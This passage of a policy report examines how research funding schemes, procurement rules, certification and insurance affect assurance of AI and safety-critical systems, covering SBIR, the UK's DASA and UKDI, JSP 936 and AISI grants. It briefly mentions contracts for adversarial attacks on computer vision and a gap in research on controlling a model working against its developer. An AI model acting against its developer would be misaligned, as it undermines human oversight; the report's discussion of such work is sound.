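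One analysis compared the least specific third of conventional topics with the rest, using 19,494 proposals from 2003 to 2019. Winning an award raised the chance of a patent by 7.4 percentage points more in the less specific topics than in the others. The difference was 7.8 points for highly original patents and 6.4 for highly cited ones. The effect on military contracts was also larger in the less specific topics, by 6.2 points, but this difference was only weakly significant and weakened once the researchers adjusted for the type of firm and technology. There was no clear difference in the effect on venture capital.

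This may help explain why the energy awards did so well. Department of Energy topics tend to cover a whole area, such as solar hardware and software, and leave the firm to choose what to build. The department also gives a larger share of its awards to newcomers.

### Firms that keep winning

Critics use the term "SBIR mills" for firms that depend on repeated awards and sell little to anyone else. If a conventional award mainly leads to more SBIR awards, as the Air Force study suggests, the programme may be helping to create such firms.

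The National Academies' *Review of the SBIR and STTR Programs at the Department of Defense* (2026) reaches a different conclusion from the critics. Of 5,542 firms that won defence Phase 1 awards between 2012 and 2023, 55% won only one, while 17 firms won more than 100 each. Firms with more than 50 Phase 1 awards in the previous five years received 13% of the total. From 2012 to 2018, about 60% of these firms' Phase 1 projects went on to Phase 2, compared with 45% to 50% for other firms. The review found that firms with more than five Phase 1 awards were more likely to join the wider defence industry than firms with fewer.

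These findings are compatible with the Air Force study, because an experienced supplier can be very useful to the military even if its conventional awards did little to make it useful. A firm that wins its sixth award was probably more capable than average before its first, and the National Academies' comparisons do not separate that advantage from the effect of the awards. Howell and colleagues do separate them, and found no increase in later military contracts from conventional awards, even when they included repeat winners.

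Repeat awards might also be good for assurance, though neither study tested this. Checking a complicated system takes people who know it well, and they may need years of work for the same customer to learn it. Cohen, Feldman and Stern, who took part in the National Academies' reviews, describe many experienced firms as durable stores of engineering expertise in fields where private demand is uncertain. A firm that had spent ten years finding faults in the Navy's software could have few patents, no venture capital and a long list of SBIR awards, and so fit the Air Force study's description of lock-in.

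Open topics have reduced the Air Force's reliance on such firms, whose share of its Phase 1 awards fell from 12.7% to 6.4% between 2012 and 2023. In 2022 Congress required every participating defence agency to offer at least one open topic a year. The National Academies recommend making open topics optional, because smaller agencies struggle to review so many proposals and may not get the specialised skills they need.

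### What the evaluations count

The Air Force study's main outcomes are contracts, investment, patents and further SBIR awards, none of which measures whether a product was safe or reliable. A later military contract comes closest, because a careful buyer may have tested the product first. But the study counts any contract worth more than $50,000 and links it to the firm rather than the technology, so a firm that won an award for a drone and later sold the Air Force unrelated software would count as a success.

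Howell and colleagues had good reason to choose these measures, which follow the goals that Congress and the Pentagon set for the programme. The Air Force reports its results in much the same way. For fiscal year 2025, its research laboratory (AFRL) announced 1,049 contracts, 438 moves into Phase 3 worth $8.1 billion, and a "transition rate" of 35%.

Evaluators find it hard to establish even whether the military used the technology. The National Academies found that firms in the defence programmes eventually attracted more than four dollars of other defence funding for each SBIR dollar. But the Academies rarely found evidence that the military had bought the firms' products directly, partly because agencies record Phase 3 poorly and small firms often sell through larger contractors. GAO concluded that Phase 3 data were too unreliable to show whether open or conventional topics led to more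 sales.

Medicine is a partial exception. According to the essay in Issues in Science and Technology, about a third of the firms that won awards from the National Institutes of Health went on to obtain either a trademark or clearance from the US medical regulator, the Food and Drug Administration, to sell a product. The combined figure is of little use for measuring assurance, because only clearance, which involves a regulator examining the product, provides some evidence of safety. Still, the figure suggests that evaluators record safety evidence more readily when somebody requires firms to produce it.

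The choice of measures also affects what firms do. Under rules that Congress passed in 2022 and took effect in April 2023, firms with more than 50 Phase 2 awards in ten years must reach a set level of private sales or investment per award or face limits on new awards. The 2026 law kept such benchmarks. This is another example of the multitask problem, because a firm close to the threshold has a reason to choose projects that investors like over a safety tool that only the government would use. Cohen, Feldman and Stern warn against judging the programme by any single measure, though they are concerned about neglected defence and energy technologies rather than safety.

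### Why specifying assurance might not work either

An open topic gives firms no particular reason to work on assurance. Firms propose to adapt something they are already developing for private customers, and reviewers score commercial potential alongside technical merit. The advantage of open topics in winning military contracts rose from 9.4 points in the full sample to 16.4 in a test that left out aerospace and defence firms. The format seems to suit products with a wide civilian market. Software for testing AI systems could have such a market, so open topics don't exclude assurance, but it has to compete with everything else that investors might want.

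An agency could instead write a conventional topic that asks for assurance. Some existing topics come close, such as an Air Force request for a way to "Measure the Health of High Impedance Resistive Materials". But conventional topics produced no measurable benefit except more SBIR awards, and an assurance topic could fail for the same reasons. Officials may ask for the wrong thing, particularly where no established method exists, and the work may go to firms that are better at winning awards than at getting their results used.

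Good assurance work might also look like failure on these measures. Howell and colleagues argue that a prototype is useless to the military until a further contract puts it into service. That is reasonable for a drone, but a report identifying a dangerous fault in an existing aircraft is useful as soon as it arrives. Its writers might never patent anything or need another contract. In a summary for the Cato Institute, the researchers accept that conventional topics may have benefits they did not observe, and say they cannot be sure that switching entirely to open topics would be best.

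The result for less specific topics suggests a compromise in which an agency names the property it wants, such as early warning that a drone's vision system is about to fail, and lets firms choose the method. The evidence is mostly from patents, so it shows that broader requests produce more inventions, but not whether those inventions improve safety.

A customer who needs the answer would probably also help. When the study began, most conventional topics came from the Air Force's research laboratory, which would not necessarily use the product. The Air Force now says its specific topics have "a known Air Force customer" (AFWERX, *Specific Topic*). If that customer also has to approve the system for use, a firm that does good assurance work has a better chance of a later sale.

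Researchers could test some of this using the public summaries of winning SBIR projects. They could apply the Air Force study's text-sorting method to identify awards for testing, verification or monitoring of AI, then count them by agency and type of topic. Finding out whether those awards made anything safer would be much harder, because someone would have to follow each method into use and record which systems it checked, what faults it detected, and how often those systems failed afterwards.

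## What does the record of the UK Defence and Security Accelerator show?

Howell and colleagues compared the Air Force's open topics with the open call run by Britain's Defence and Security Accelerator (DASA). The UK Ministry of Defence launched DASA in December 2016 to find new ideas beyond its usual suppliers. In its strategy for 2024 to 2026, DASA reported that it had invested £285 million in 1,519 projects. The ministry has since merged DASA into a larger body, UK Defence Innovation (UKDI), which runs competitions in much the same way.

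### Small contracts instead of cohorts

DASA mostly worked by finding a government department with a problem and a budget, inviting proposals, and giving contracts to the best ones. A typical accelerator instead trains a cohort of young firms for a few months and then presents them to investors. In DASA's themed competitions, the department described the problem, and DASA usually covered the full cost of the work. The open call accepted any idea that might help defence or security. DASA's *Overarching Competition Document* for 2025 set out four rounds a year, with "innovation focus areas" that pointed applicants towards particular problems. Themed competitions therefore resembled SBIR's conventional topics, and the open call resembled its open topics.

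The average award is about £188,000. Bournemouth University's *Predictive cyber analytics funding opportunity* (2018) advertised a DASA competition with £1 million for five to ten projects of up to six months. In 2022–23, the 38 contracts in the open call's "Rapid Impact" strand ranged from £45,600 to just under £400,000, according to DASA's *Defence and Security Accelerator funded contracts*. A themed competition on disruptive science paid no more than £50,000 per project. By far the largest contract was for safety research in a broad sense. It gave the University of Southampton £2.5 million to study how whole-body vibration injures people.

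DASA described a technology's maturity by its technology readiness level, from 1 (basic principles) to 9 (a system proven in use). It accepted ideas at any level, but in many later competitions it asked for level 6 by the end of the contract. *Reducing cyber risk across Defence*, an £880,000 competition for tools that make systems secure by default, defined level 6 as a "technology model or prototype demonstration in a relevant environment". A technology therefore reaches level 6 by working in a demonstration, and its level does not indicate how often it fails.

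In its strategy, DASA counted 43 projects that were providing new or improved capabilities to defence and security users, just under 3% of those it had funded. This is a harsh measure, because many of the others were early research or had only recently begun. A separate open call for security ideas, with £20 million from the Treasury, funded 63 projects, of which more than 10% were in operational use.

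### How DASA chose projects

DASA's *Assessment process and criteria* describes three tests. A proposal had to be desirable, meaning that somebody in defence or security needed it; feasible, with a technically sound idea and a capable team; and viable, with a realistic plan and a fair price. Government experts assessed each proposal, a moderator recommended whether to fund it, and a meeting of officials made the final decision.

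Under feasibility, DASA asked for "a robust testing regime with clear and quantifiable measures of progress and performance". A firm could meet this by promising to measure either how often its system failed or the system's speed and range.

DASA also replaced the "Risk" heading in its feasibility criteria with "Ambition, challenge and advantage", partly, it said, to avoid confusion with the project's risk register. The change probably wasn't a retreat from safety, because the old text concerned technical risks to the project, and assessors still had to check that applicants had identified project risks and planned for them. Neither version covered what would happen if the finished product failed in use.

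DASA paid winning firms for agreed work, so it put less direct pressure on them than a prize would. A firm that spent a month on testing did not lose money to a rival that skipped it. The stronger incentive came from potential funders of the next stage, because a contract of this size rarely produces a finished product.

### What the 2025 impact study counted

In May 2025, DASA published the *Defence and Security Accelerator Growth Impact Report 2025* (2025), a study of its economic effects by the data company Beauhurst. According to the study, DASA had backed 461 small and medium-sized firms, which later raised £592 million from investors and added 1,842 jobs. The firms also generated about £972 million of gross value added (roughly staff pay plus operating surplus) between 2019 and 2023, or £974 million by the study's other count.

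Beauhurst's analysis does not show whether DASA caused any of this growth, because it had no comparison group. The Air Force study, by contrast, compared winners with applicants just below the cutoff. Beauhurst itself said it was making no causal claims. As with SBIR, the winners were probably stronger firms to begin with.

Some of the totals also depend on very few firms. Only 107 of the 461 raised any equity after their DASA contract. One of them, Osler Diagnostics, which makes a medical testing device, raised £109 million, or 18% of the total.

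The value-added figure covers 53 firms, because smaller companies do not have to file the accounts needed to calculate it. It includes each firm's whole output after its first DASA funding, whether or not DASA's project contributed to it. Two firms account for £101 million of the total. One of them, TMD Technologies, makes microwave tubes and dates from a management buyout in 1995, 21 years before DASA existed.

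Annual value added almost quadrupled, from £81.5 million in 2019 to £320 million in 2023, mostly because the calculation included more firms. The number of firms rose from 17 to 53, while the average value added per firm rose from £4.79 million to £6.04 million.

The study comes closest to measuring DASA's effect by comparing hiring before and after funding at 205 firms that won it within five years of being founded. These firms each added an average of 0.91 employees a year in the three years before funding and 1.55 a year in the three years after. If DASA caused the whole increase, that would be about 390 extra jobs across these firms over three years. But young firms often hire more as they get older, so DASA's share could be much smaller.

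Beauhurst also noted that investment in DASA's firms more than tripled in 2024, while investment in UK companies as a whole fell by 19%. This comparison is better evidence than the firms' figures alone, but by then investors had other reasons to favour defence technology, including the war in Ukraine and rising military budgets.

DASA could have commissioned a much better study by comparing the applicants it funded with those whose proposals were good enough to fund but missed out, often because the money had run out. In 2021–22, it assessed 761 proposals and funded 167. It also kept a record of the fundable proposals that missed out and looked for other backers for them over the next 12 months. The comparison would be less clean than the Air Force study's, because officials could weigh strategy as well as merit and some of the unfunded applicants later found money elsewhere. It would still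 give a far better idea of what DASA's funding achieved, though like the Air Force study, it would not cover assurance unless someone added a measure of it.

### Contracts to break AI

None of DASA's 12 themed competitions in 2022–23 was about testing or assuring AI. In its list of contracts for that year, two of the 84 open-call contracts had titles about attacking AI systems, and both went to Advai, a small British firm.

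One contract, worth £296,415, was for an attack on computer vision systems that needs only one attempt. The other was for physical patches that confuse such systems when they appear in a camera's view. It was worth £314,434 and ran for 11 months in 2023 (Contracts Finder, 2023). Advai's chief executive describes the firm's mission as "We don't make AI - we break it" in DASA's case study *When AI assurance saves lives*.

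This kind of assurance work suits an accelerator unusually well because the firm can show a buyer a successful attack in a few minutes, and that is enough to refute a claim that the system is secure. However, the firm has little to show if the attack fails.

Advai is also one of five contractors on a £17.5 million award to support the Defence AI Centre, according to Find a Tender. The work covers AI assurance, generative AI and other subjects, and Advai's share cannot be worked out from the total. Still, an accelerator backed an AI assurance firm from 2020, and the firm went on to win further defence work, which counts against the strong claim that accelerators reward only capability.

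The themed competition closest to assurance that year concerned CHERI, a processor design that blocks many memory errors in hardware. DASA awarded 15 contracts worth about £1.43 million in total to try it in drones, military vehicles, surveillance sensors and other equipment. One firm planned to combine it with seL4, the verified operating-system core that DARPA's researchers used in HACMS. Researchers had already spent more than a decade developing CHERI with funding from elsewhere, so DASA could pay for short trials. DARPA's Capstone accelerator has the same advantage.

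Other DASA competitions for AI and autonomy concentrated on what the technology could do. Nine projects shared £3 million in the second phase of a competition on AI for future warships, according to techUK's *£3m to fund new wave of Artificial Intelligence for the Military*. Army Technology's *DASA awards contracts to fast-track autonomous vehicles* reports 21 contracts, worth £2.1 million in total, for autonomous vehicles that work in harsh environments, which is partly a matter of robustness. The security open call also funded Trilateral Research to develop AI that explains its findings to police investigating child exploitation, which is a form of auditability.

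One year of titles is too little to estimate how much DASA spent on AI assurance over its lifetime. Later records are less useful. DASA's *Defence and Security Accelerator funding* (2017), the index of its spending data, shows that from the start of 2024 it published only totals for each competition. For April to June 2024, for example, DASA reported £514,000 for innovation focus areas without naming any projects.

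### A competition for better testing

DASA did run competitions specifically about testing. One focus area, *Unlocking the true potential of Test and Evaluation for Defence*, offered £50,000 to £200,000 for projects of about six months. A larger competition followed, with applications due in January 2026. It offered £1 million in total, or about £250,000 per project, for projects of up to 11 months, according to DASA's *Delivering Future Advantage Through Testing and Evaluation*.

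Half of this competition was for test equipment that can be moved to wherever the forces are using a system. The other half was for faster ways to assure new technology, including ways to produce the evidence that a safety regulator needs. The ministry explained that it was developing equipment faster than it could test it, and that assurance often came at the end of development, too late to influence the design. Feakins and colleagues make a similar complaint about safety cases for AI.

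DASA gave two examples of earlier projects. One was a device that brings down a drone before it can leave a test area. It works independently of the drone's systems, so a fault in the drone's software should not disable it. The other was a platform for rechecking AI components, including systems that combine several models, when someone moves them to a new setting. This addresses the problem of AI test results going out of date.

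The entry conditions still favoured demonstration. DASA would reject a proposal before full assessment unless it included a demonstration, a written final report, a prototype at level 6 and a promise to help with publicity. It ruled out studies that only summarised existing literature and projects that only tested an already developed capability. In DASA's *Delivering Future Advantage Through Testing and Evaluation Webinar Clarifications* (2025), the organisers told applicants they were "not looking for incremental improvements".

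Under these rules, DASA was buying new tools for assurance, and a firm could not use the money just to find out whether an existing drone was safe. A careful analysis of how a system might fail would also have had to produce something that could be demonstrated. The rules are reasonable for an innovation fund, since other budgets can pay for routine testing.

A demonstration is not enough even for a safety tool such as the device for bringing down drones. If a team triggered it 50 times without a failure, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate would still be about 6%, by the rule of three. A safety regulator would probably want much stronger evidence before allowing flights near people, and most of that evidence would have to come from the design. The projects in the 2026 competition have until 31 March 2027 to finish, so it is too early to judge what they achieved.

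### Pitches and short programmes

DASA also helped firms find investors and customers. Clare Green, one of its regional advisers, described helping ideas through the feasibility and demonstrator stages "so they are investor-ready" (DASA, 2022). DASA's annual Investment Showcase, where firms pitched to investors, reached its sixth year in November 2024, according to Defence Online.

A demonstration can persuade a military buyer. Glic, a Scottish start-up, had built a hitch that connects a car to a trailer automatically, and in 2019 DASA gave it £99,000 to adapt the design for military vehicles. According to DASA, the British Army became keen to fund it after hearing about the idea and seeing a video of the hitch working. A video is weak evidence of reliability, because the maker can choose which attempt to show. But the Army then held its own trial, in which the hitch connected a trailer to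 a Land Rover, which towed it safely over uneven ground. DASA chose this case as a success story, so it doesn't show how often this happens.

NATO's Defence Innovation Accelerator for the North Atlantic (DIANA) is closer to a typical accelerator. DASA and several partners won the contract to run its UK site, one of 13 in the 2025 programme. Firms spend six months getting expert guidance, meeting defence users and gaining access to investors, including the NATO Innovation Fund.

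The deadline in such a programme could favour visible performance. A firm with six weeks left before it meets investors can make its demonstration smoother or run hundreds of tests that the audience will never see. This is the multitask problem again. Investors can ask about failures, but a young firm usually has too short a record to give a convincing answer.

Economists have measured whether accelerators help firms, but not whether accelerators have this effect on testing. In *The Effects of Business Accelerators on Venture Performance*, Gonzalez-Uribe and Leatherbee (2018) studied Start-Up Chile, a government programme that gave young firms about $40,000 and shared office space. Some firms also won places at a school for entrepreneurs through a pitch competition. They compared firms on either side of the selection cutoffs and found that the money and office space alone had no measurable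 effect, but that adding the school significantly improved performance.

*Do Accelerators Work? If So, How?* (Hallen, Cohen and Bingham, 2020) compared firms that entered American accelerators with similar firms, including some that had nearly got in. It found that many but not all of the accelerators helped, and that intensive advice from mentors, customers and others was an important reason.

If advice matters this much, an accelerator could also teach firms about assurance. A mentor from a safety regulator could explain what evidence the firm will eventually need while the design is still cheap to change. DIANA has test centres as well as accelerator sites, so its firms may have somewhere to collect that evidence. But neither study measured the safety of the firms' products. The evidence that accelerators favour visible performance therefore comes mainly from their rules and a few cases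 like Glic's, and nobody has shown that accelerators reduce how much firms test.

DASA also offered loans of £100,000 to £1 million to help firms commercialise products that had already reached level 6. It told the loan assessors that there would be no demonstration or final technical report at the end. The loans favour firms that can sell a product and repay the money, so they support assurance only if customers ask for it.

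### From DASA to UK Defence Innovation

The ministry launched UKDI on 1 July 2025, bringing together DASA and several other innovation teams. In *A new era for Defence Innovation*, UKDI promised a protected budget of at least £400 million a year and full operation by July 2026. DASA had averaged about £35 million a year. It closed on 2 February 2026, according to the government's official record, *Defence and Security Accelerator*.

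*Same, Same but Different?*, a commentary from the defence think tank RUSI, argues that defence procurement has evolved to minimise risk and gives officials little reason to make room for innovation. It predicts that people will judge UKDI by whether it delivers technology faster and at a larger scale than its predecessors. That could encourage officials to accept weaker evidence, or to value the faster testing methods that DASA was trying to buy.

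The format of the competitions has changed little so far. In July 2026, UKDI offered up to £900,000 for space projects lasting up to 18 months, with technology between technology readiness levels 3 and 6. UKDI's *Rapid Detection of Toxic Gases (Phase 2)* (2026), which opened in November, offers at least £1 million for devices that warn of dangerous gas in busy places. Firms can expect about £250,000 each, and their devices have to reach level 6 or 7. A useful detector has to miss very few leaks and raise very few false alarms, but reaching the required level doesn't guarantee either. Much will depend on what evidence the Home Office, which is co-funding the competition, wants to see before anyone installs a detector.

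## Is the funding model the cause, or is it that few buyers demand assurance?

Firms may build whatever their later customers require. If the Home Office refuses to install a gas detector without evidence of its error rates, the maker has a reason to collect that evidence, whether its first funding was a prize, a grant or a loan. If no customer asks for such evidence, even generous funding for assurance can produce methods that few people use, as happened for years after HACMS. On this view, the funding instrument matters much less than the purchase that follows it.

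### Research contracts with a sale at the end

*Guaranteed Demand and Corporate R&D* (Belenzon and Cioaca, 2025) shows that later purchases can change what firms spend on research. It studies US government research contracts, which often carry an implicit promise that a firm that does well will get the production contract without competing for it.

*The Role of Government Procurement in American Innovation* (Cioaca, 2025), the longer version of the study, gives the example of NASA's Moon lander. In April 2021 NASA chose SpaceX alone for a $2.9 billion development contract. Three months later Blue Origin, which had lost, offered to put up to $2 billion of its own money into the work to stay in the competition. NASA did not respond, but in 2023 it gave Blue Origin a contract worth up to $3.4 billion for a second lander.

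The researchers matched $4.2 trillion of federal contracts to publicly traded firms and followed 4,520 firms between 1980 and 2015. A promising technology can attract government contracts and private research at the same time, so a simple comparison would mislead. The researchers therefore predicted each firm's contracts from budget changes that had little to do with the firm, such as windfalls agencies received from Congress. They also studied the end of the Cold War, when new national priorities moved contracts between industries.

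An extra $10 million in research contracts led firms to spend $5.3 million more of their own money on research. Their scientists published 3% more, and the firms employed 12% more renowned scientists, but patents did not increase. The Cold War comparison also showed an increase in scientific research but no change in total research spending, so the evidence for the $5.3 million figure is weaker than the evidence that scientific research increased.

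Research contracts don't mention the promise of a later sale, so the researchers had to infer its effect. They expected the effect to be stronger in large firms, which can usually manufacture what they invent, and in industries where the government often buys without competition. Each figure in the table is roughly the percentage rise in publications that follows a 1% rise in research contracts.

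| Group | Effect on publications | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Large firms | 0.050 | 0.023 |
| Small firms | −0.003 | 0.026 |
| Industries with many noncompetitive purchases | 0.102 | 0.051 |
| Other industries | 0.037 | 0.019 |

Both gaps are in the expected direction, but by a rough calculation neither is statistically significant on its own. A comparison between agencies points the same way. Research contracts from the Army, Navy and Air Force increased publications, while DARPA's did not. The three services awarded at least half of their production spending without competition, compared with 0.2% for DARPA. But DARPA also picks different projects, which could explain some of the difference in publications.

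*The Private Value of Innovating for the Government* (Arora, Belenzon and colleagues, 2025) links the private returns from research contracts to later production contracts, but only for noncompetitive awards to large or vertically integrated firms. A start-up leaving an accelerator can expect much less from the prospect of a production contract, although the Air Force's open awards suggest that a likely military customer helps small firms attract investors.

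None of this work measured safety. It suggests that firms will invest in whatever wins the later sale, which would include assurance if the buyer required it. If the buyer doesn't, a guaranteed sale could weaken assurance, because no rival can win the contract by offering better evidence. The promise of a later sale is also part of how the government designs its research funding, so the funding model and buyer demand overlap as explanations. That promise has become less common. The noncompetitive share of production spending fell from 57% in 1980 to 34% in 2020.

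### Aircraft software, where assurance is a condition of sale

AI mostly lacks the kind of rule that binds buyers in civil aviation, where an airline cannot put a new airliner into service until a regulator, such as the US Federal Aviation Administration, has certified the design. For the software, manufacturers usually follow DO-178C, a standard published by an industry committee in 2011, which the regulator accepts as a way to meet its rules.

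Engineers first work out what would happen if each function failed. Software whose failure could be catastrophic is Level A and must meet 71 objectives. Level D software, whose failure would have only minor effects, must meet 26, and Level E software, whose failure would not affect safety, must meet none. The objectives include tracing every requirement to the code that carries it out, and the code back to the requirements. For many Level A objectives, someone other than the developer must do the checking.

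Level A also has a demanding rule for tests, which must show that each condition in a decision can change the result by itself. For example, software might let a pilot reverse the engines' thrust only if the aircraft is on the ground, the engines are idling and the pilot has pulled a lever. These three conditions have eight possible combinations, but the rule takes only four tests: one with all three conditions true, and three with a different condition false each time. A decision with ten conditions has 1,024 combinations but may need only 11 tests.

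The process provides evidence of how carefully engineers built the software, but it doesn't provide a failure rate. That is reasonable given Butler and Finelli's finding that nobody could run enough trials to measure failures this rare.

Most of the cost of assurance is skilled labour to write requirements, review code and keep records that link the two. Estimates of the added cost vary widely, partly because manufacturers rarely publish figures. Updates are slow and expensive because engineers have to analyse what each change affects and repeat the relevant checks. An AI company that releases a new model every few months would find this very hard.

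Certification can also fail. Boeing's safety assessment for the 737 MAX rated unintended activation of MCAS, a flight-control function, as "major" in normal flight, two grades below catastrophic. It assumed that pilots would respond quickly. Two crashes, in 2018 and 2019, killed 346 people. As with the geofence in HACMS, careful checking against a specification did not help where the specification was wrong.

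Every aircraft manufacturer has to pass the same certification, however it paid for its research. This is good evidence that a strict condition of sale can produce assurance under many kinds of funding. It is weaker evidence about AI, because aviation software has requirements that engineers can trace to code.

### What Britain's defence ministry asks for

The nearest British equivalent for military AI is JSP 936, the UK Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024). It applies to all defence projects that include AI, and on paper it requires a lot of assurance.

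Project teams must analyse the hazards that AI introduces and test the system across its intended operating conditions, including realistic edge cases. They must also show that it behaves safely given inputs outside those conditions, and keep monitoring it in use. Suppliers must show that they have the people, processes and experience to justify confidence in their product. The ministry must not adopt a system if the difficulty of assuring it creates too much risk.

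But a cover note calls the directive an "aiming point or ideal end state", because many supporting tools are still in development. Teams that can't meet a requirement should understand the risk and plan how to comply later. Some provisions that matter to suppliers are also worded less strictly. Teams "should", rather than "must", provide evidence that they have tested enough, and contracts "should consider" support throughout the system's life.

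The directive also states that engineers using machine learning often lose the link between requirements and software. Aviation's method depends on that link, so a buyer who demanded the same evidence for AI could not always get it.

The ministry's review of the first year, *Laying the Groundwork* (2025), described its work on responsible AI as being at a "formative stage". All the organisations that reported wanted more skilled staff, and the review noted a pressing need for more consistent contract terms. *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era* (2026), from the American think tank CSIS, found that the duties to monitor AI and reassess modified models had not yet become concrete contract terms. A supplier could therefore win a contract without having to pay for monitoring or reassessment.

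The ministry is also trying to buy faster. Since April 2026 it has sent software and AI through a three-month fast lane. It previously took an average of 6.5 years to award contracts worth more than £20 million. Three months may be enough to review a supplier's existing evidence, but it is very little time to produce evidence about rare failures.

The AI Model Arena, one of the UK Ministry of Defence's new tools for choosing suppliers, can assess up to 100 models at once. The ministry calls it a "demonstration by doing" mechanism and built it with Advai, the firm that DASA had paid to attack AI systems. According to CSIS, it tests models with varied inputs and under adversarial conditions, so it can reveal weaknesses that a supplier's own demonstration would hide. But it is still a pilot, and there is no set process for using its results in the checks made once a system is in use.

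### What the Pentagon asks for

US law makes testing part of the purchase of major weapons. Before a weapon goes into full production, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation must report to Congress and the Pentagon on whether the tests were adequate and whether the weapon works in realistic conditions. An unfavourable report does not block the purchase, so the Director's office has less power than an aviation regulator. A 2023 directive called for rigorous verification and realistic testing of autonomous weapons.

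In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office's staff cut from 94 to 46, saying this would remove duplicated work and save more than $300 million a year. The law still required major weapons to be tested, but the office had fewer people to judge the results. In January 2026 Hegseth launched seven priority AI projects, including one to develop AI agents for managing battles, and stressed speed.

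GAO found in 2023 that many parts of the Pentagon were buying or developing AI without department-wide guidance on how to acquire it. The problem is partly technical. *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?* (2026) argues that AI needs more monitoring than conventional software and needs tests that allow for uncertain behaviour.

### Who pays for AI assurance

Some buyers do pay for assurance. A 2024 survey for the UK government counted 524 firms that sold AI assurance in Britain, 84 of them specialists. *Growing the UK's AI Assurance Market in Defence and Security* (Karner, Knack et al., 2026) cites an estimate that the industry contributed £1.01 billion to the economy in 2024, and a projection of £18.8 billion by 2035 if the country removes barriers to AI adoption. The projection would require growth of about 30% a year for 11 years, so it is better read as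 an ambition than as evidence of demand.

Karner and colleagues interviewed 15 people from government and industry about defence and security. National security agencies do most of their assurance themselves and buy outside tools for specialised tests. Defence relies more on contractors because it lacks staff. Police forces hired the National Physical Laboratory to test live facial recognition for accuracy and bias. The Defence AI Centre's £17.5 million contract, which includes assurance, received 49 bids according to Find a Tender, so suppliers are evidently interested in this work.

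The interviews suggest that buyers want assurance but find it hard to buy. Assurance providers have no certification scheme, so customers struggle to tell a thorough assessment from a poor one. Some customers assume that any product they buy has already been through the necessary checks. One official said that colleagues see assurance as "standing still and thinking about the problem". Suppliers hesitate to invest when a contract may end after the pilot. Fifteen interviews cannot show how common these attitudes are, but the attitudes explain how a ministry could require assurance in principle and still buy little of it.

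### Why willing buyers may not be enough

A buyer who pays to have one system tested has little reason to invent a testing method for everyone else. Suppose a new method would cost £10 million to develop and would save each of five AI companies £4 million. Together they would save £20 million, but none would pay for it alone. Economists call the benefits that reach other firms spillovers. Competition makes the problem worse, because a company that publishes the method also helps its rivals.

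Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, argues that spillovers and large upfront costs lead AI companies to do too little safety research, and that a race for market share pushes them towards other research. Trout works for a company that insures AI and has an interest in his conclusions about insurance, though it did not fund the article.

The companies' publications fit this argument fairly well. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) sorted 80 safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. The largest group, 31 papers, was about improving the use of human feedback in training, which also makes chatbots more helpful and so easier to sell. Only two papers were about systems that are safe by design, for example through formal proofs. None was about risks from interactions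 between AI systems or controlling a model that might be working against its developer.

Companies may have done research they did not publish, and the count is now more than two years old. Delaney and colleagues expected little growth in research that deliberately creates misaligned models to study them. Anthropic has since published several such studies, so that forecast looks too pessimistic. The general pattern still makes sense, because companies have most reason to fund safety research when it also improves their products.

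Because of these spillovers, public funding still has a role even where customers are strict. Aviation regulators could demand assurance because engineers already knew how to produce much of it. For AI, a strict rule without a workable method for meeting it might stop sales or encourage the paper safety that Feakins and colleagues describe.

### What liability and insurance could change

Liability makes a company pay for harm to people who never bought its product, a harm that ordinary customers have little reason to consider. But it works poorly when the harm exceeds what the company can pay. Suppose a developer has $2 billion in assets and a 1% chance of causing $20 billion in damage. A safety measure costing $50 million would halve that chance, reducing the expected damage by $100 million, so it is worth buying for society. But the developer can lose no more than $2 billion, so the measure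 reduces its own expected loss by only $10 million and it has no financial reason to buy it.

An insurer that covered the full $20 billion would care about all of the damage. If it could check the safety measure, it could cut the premium by about $100 million, and the developer would gain by paying for the measure. If it couldn't check, the premium would stay the same and the developer would have even less reason to be careful, a problem known as moral hazard. Insurance therefore depends on good assurance methods as well as encouraging them.

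Trout estimates that commercial insurers could cover at most about $20 billion for one company. He thinks the largest technology companies could pay that much themselves but smaller developers could not, though some of those developers have grown enormously since he wrote. Existing policies probably cover most everyday AI accidents, but they almost certainly exclude war-like acts, nuclear harm and failures of critical infrastructure, which leaves catastrophic AI risks largely uninsured.

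His remedy is compulsory insurance for catastrophic risks only, ideally through a single insurer that the main developers own together. Such an insurer could also reduce the spillover problem, since it would benefit from research that made any of its members safer. Sceptics of regulation by insurance point to insurers that set prices too low to win customers, or that encouraged clients to tick boxes. A single insurer would avoid the price competition, but it could still accept box-ticking if it did not know what good evidence looked like.

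### Telling the two explanations apart

To separate the effects of funding and demand, researchers would need to compare firms that make similar products but differ in both their funding and their buyers' rules. If funding is the main cause, firms funded by prizes or accelerators should have weaker safety evidence than managed-programme teams, even when both sell to the same strict buyer. If demand is the main cause, that gap should disappear when both sell to a strict buyer, and both should do little assurance when buyers don't require it.

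No study appears to have made this comparison. Aviation supports the demand explanation, because certification applies regardless of how a manufacturer raised its money. HACMS shows that a funder can get strong assurance before military buyers ask for it, but DARPA had asked for proofs and paid for them, as a demanding customer would. HACMS therefore doesn't show what a managed programme would produce if its manager didn't ask for assurance.

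Existing schemes could provide a better test. DASA's firms included Osler Diagnostics, whose medical device has to satisfy health regulators regardless of what DASA asked for, and firms whose products need no such approval. Researchers could compare the two groups' test records, then do the same for firms in a managed programme. They could also check whether suppliers' evidence changed after JSP 936 took effect, or after the Pentagon cut its test office. Britain's defence organisations already must back their yearly statements on responsible AI with auditable evidence. That evidence would be a good place to start, but the ministry has published only a summary.

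## How do governments fund AI safety research now, and what does each scheme buy?

Spillovers give governments a reason to pay for safety methods that no company would develop alone. Two British bodies now fund such work on a fairly large scale. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests advanced models for the government and gives grants to outside researchers. ARIA, a research agency, runs managed programmes modelled on DARPA's.

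| Scheme | Instrument | Money | Selection | What teams deliver | Horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment Project (AISI) | Grants from pooled public, company and charity money | £27 million; £50,000 to £1 million each | 800+ applications, 101 shortlisted, 60 funded | Milestone reports and a final report | Set for each project |
| Systemic safety grants (AISI) | Seed grants | Up to £200,000 each | 300+ applications, 82 shortlisted, 20 funded | Research findings, some tools | 12 months |
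| Challenge Fund (AISI) | Grants | £50,000 to £200,000 each | Two stages, with help from AISI's researchers | Progress reports and research | Set for each project |
| Safeguarded AI (ARIA) | Managed programme | £59 million | Separate calls for theory, tools and applications | Theory, open-source tools, verified software | Mid-2024 to end of 2027 |
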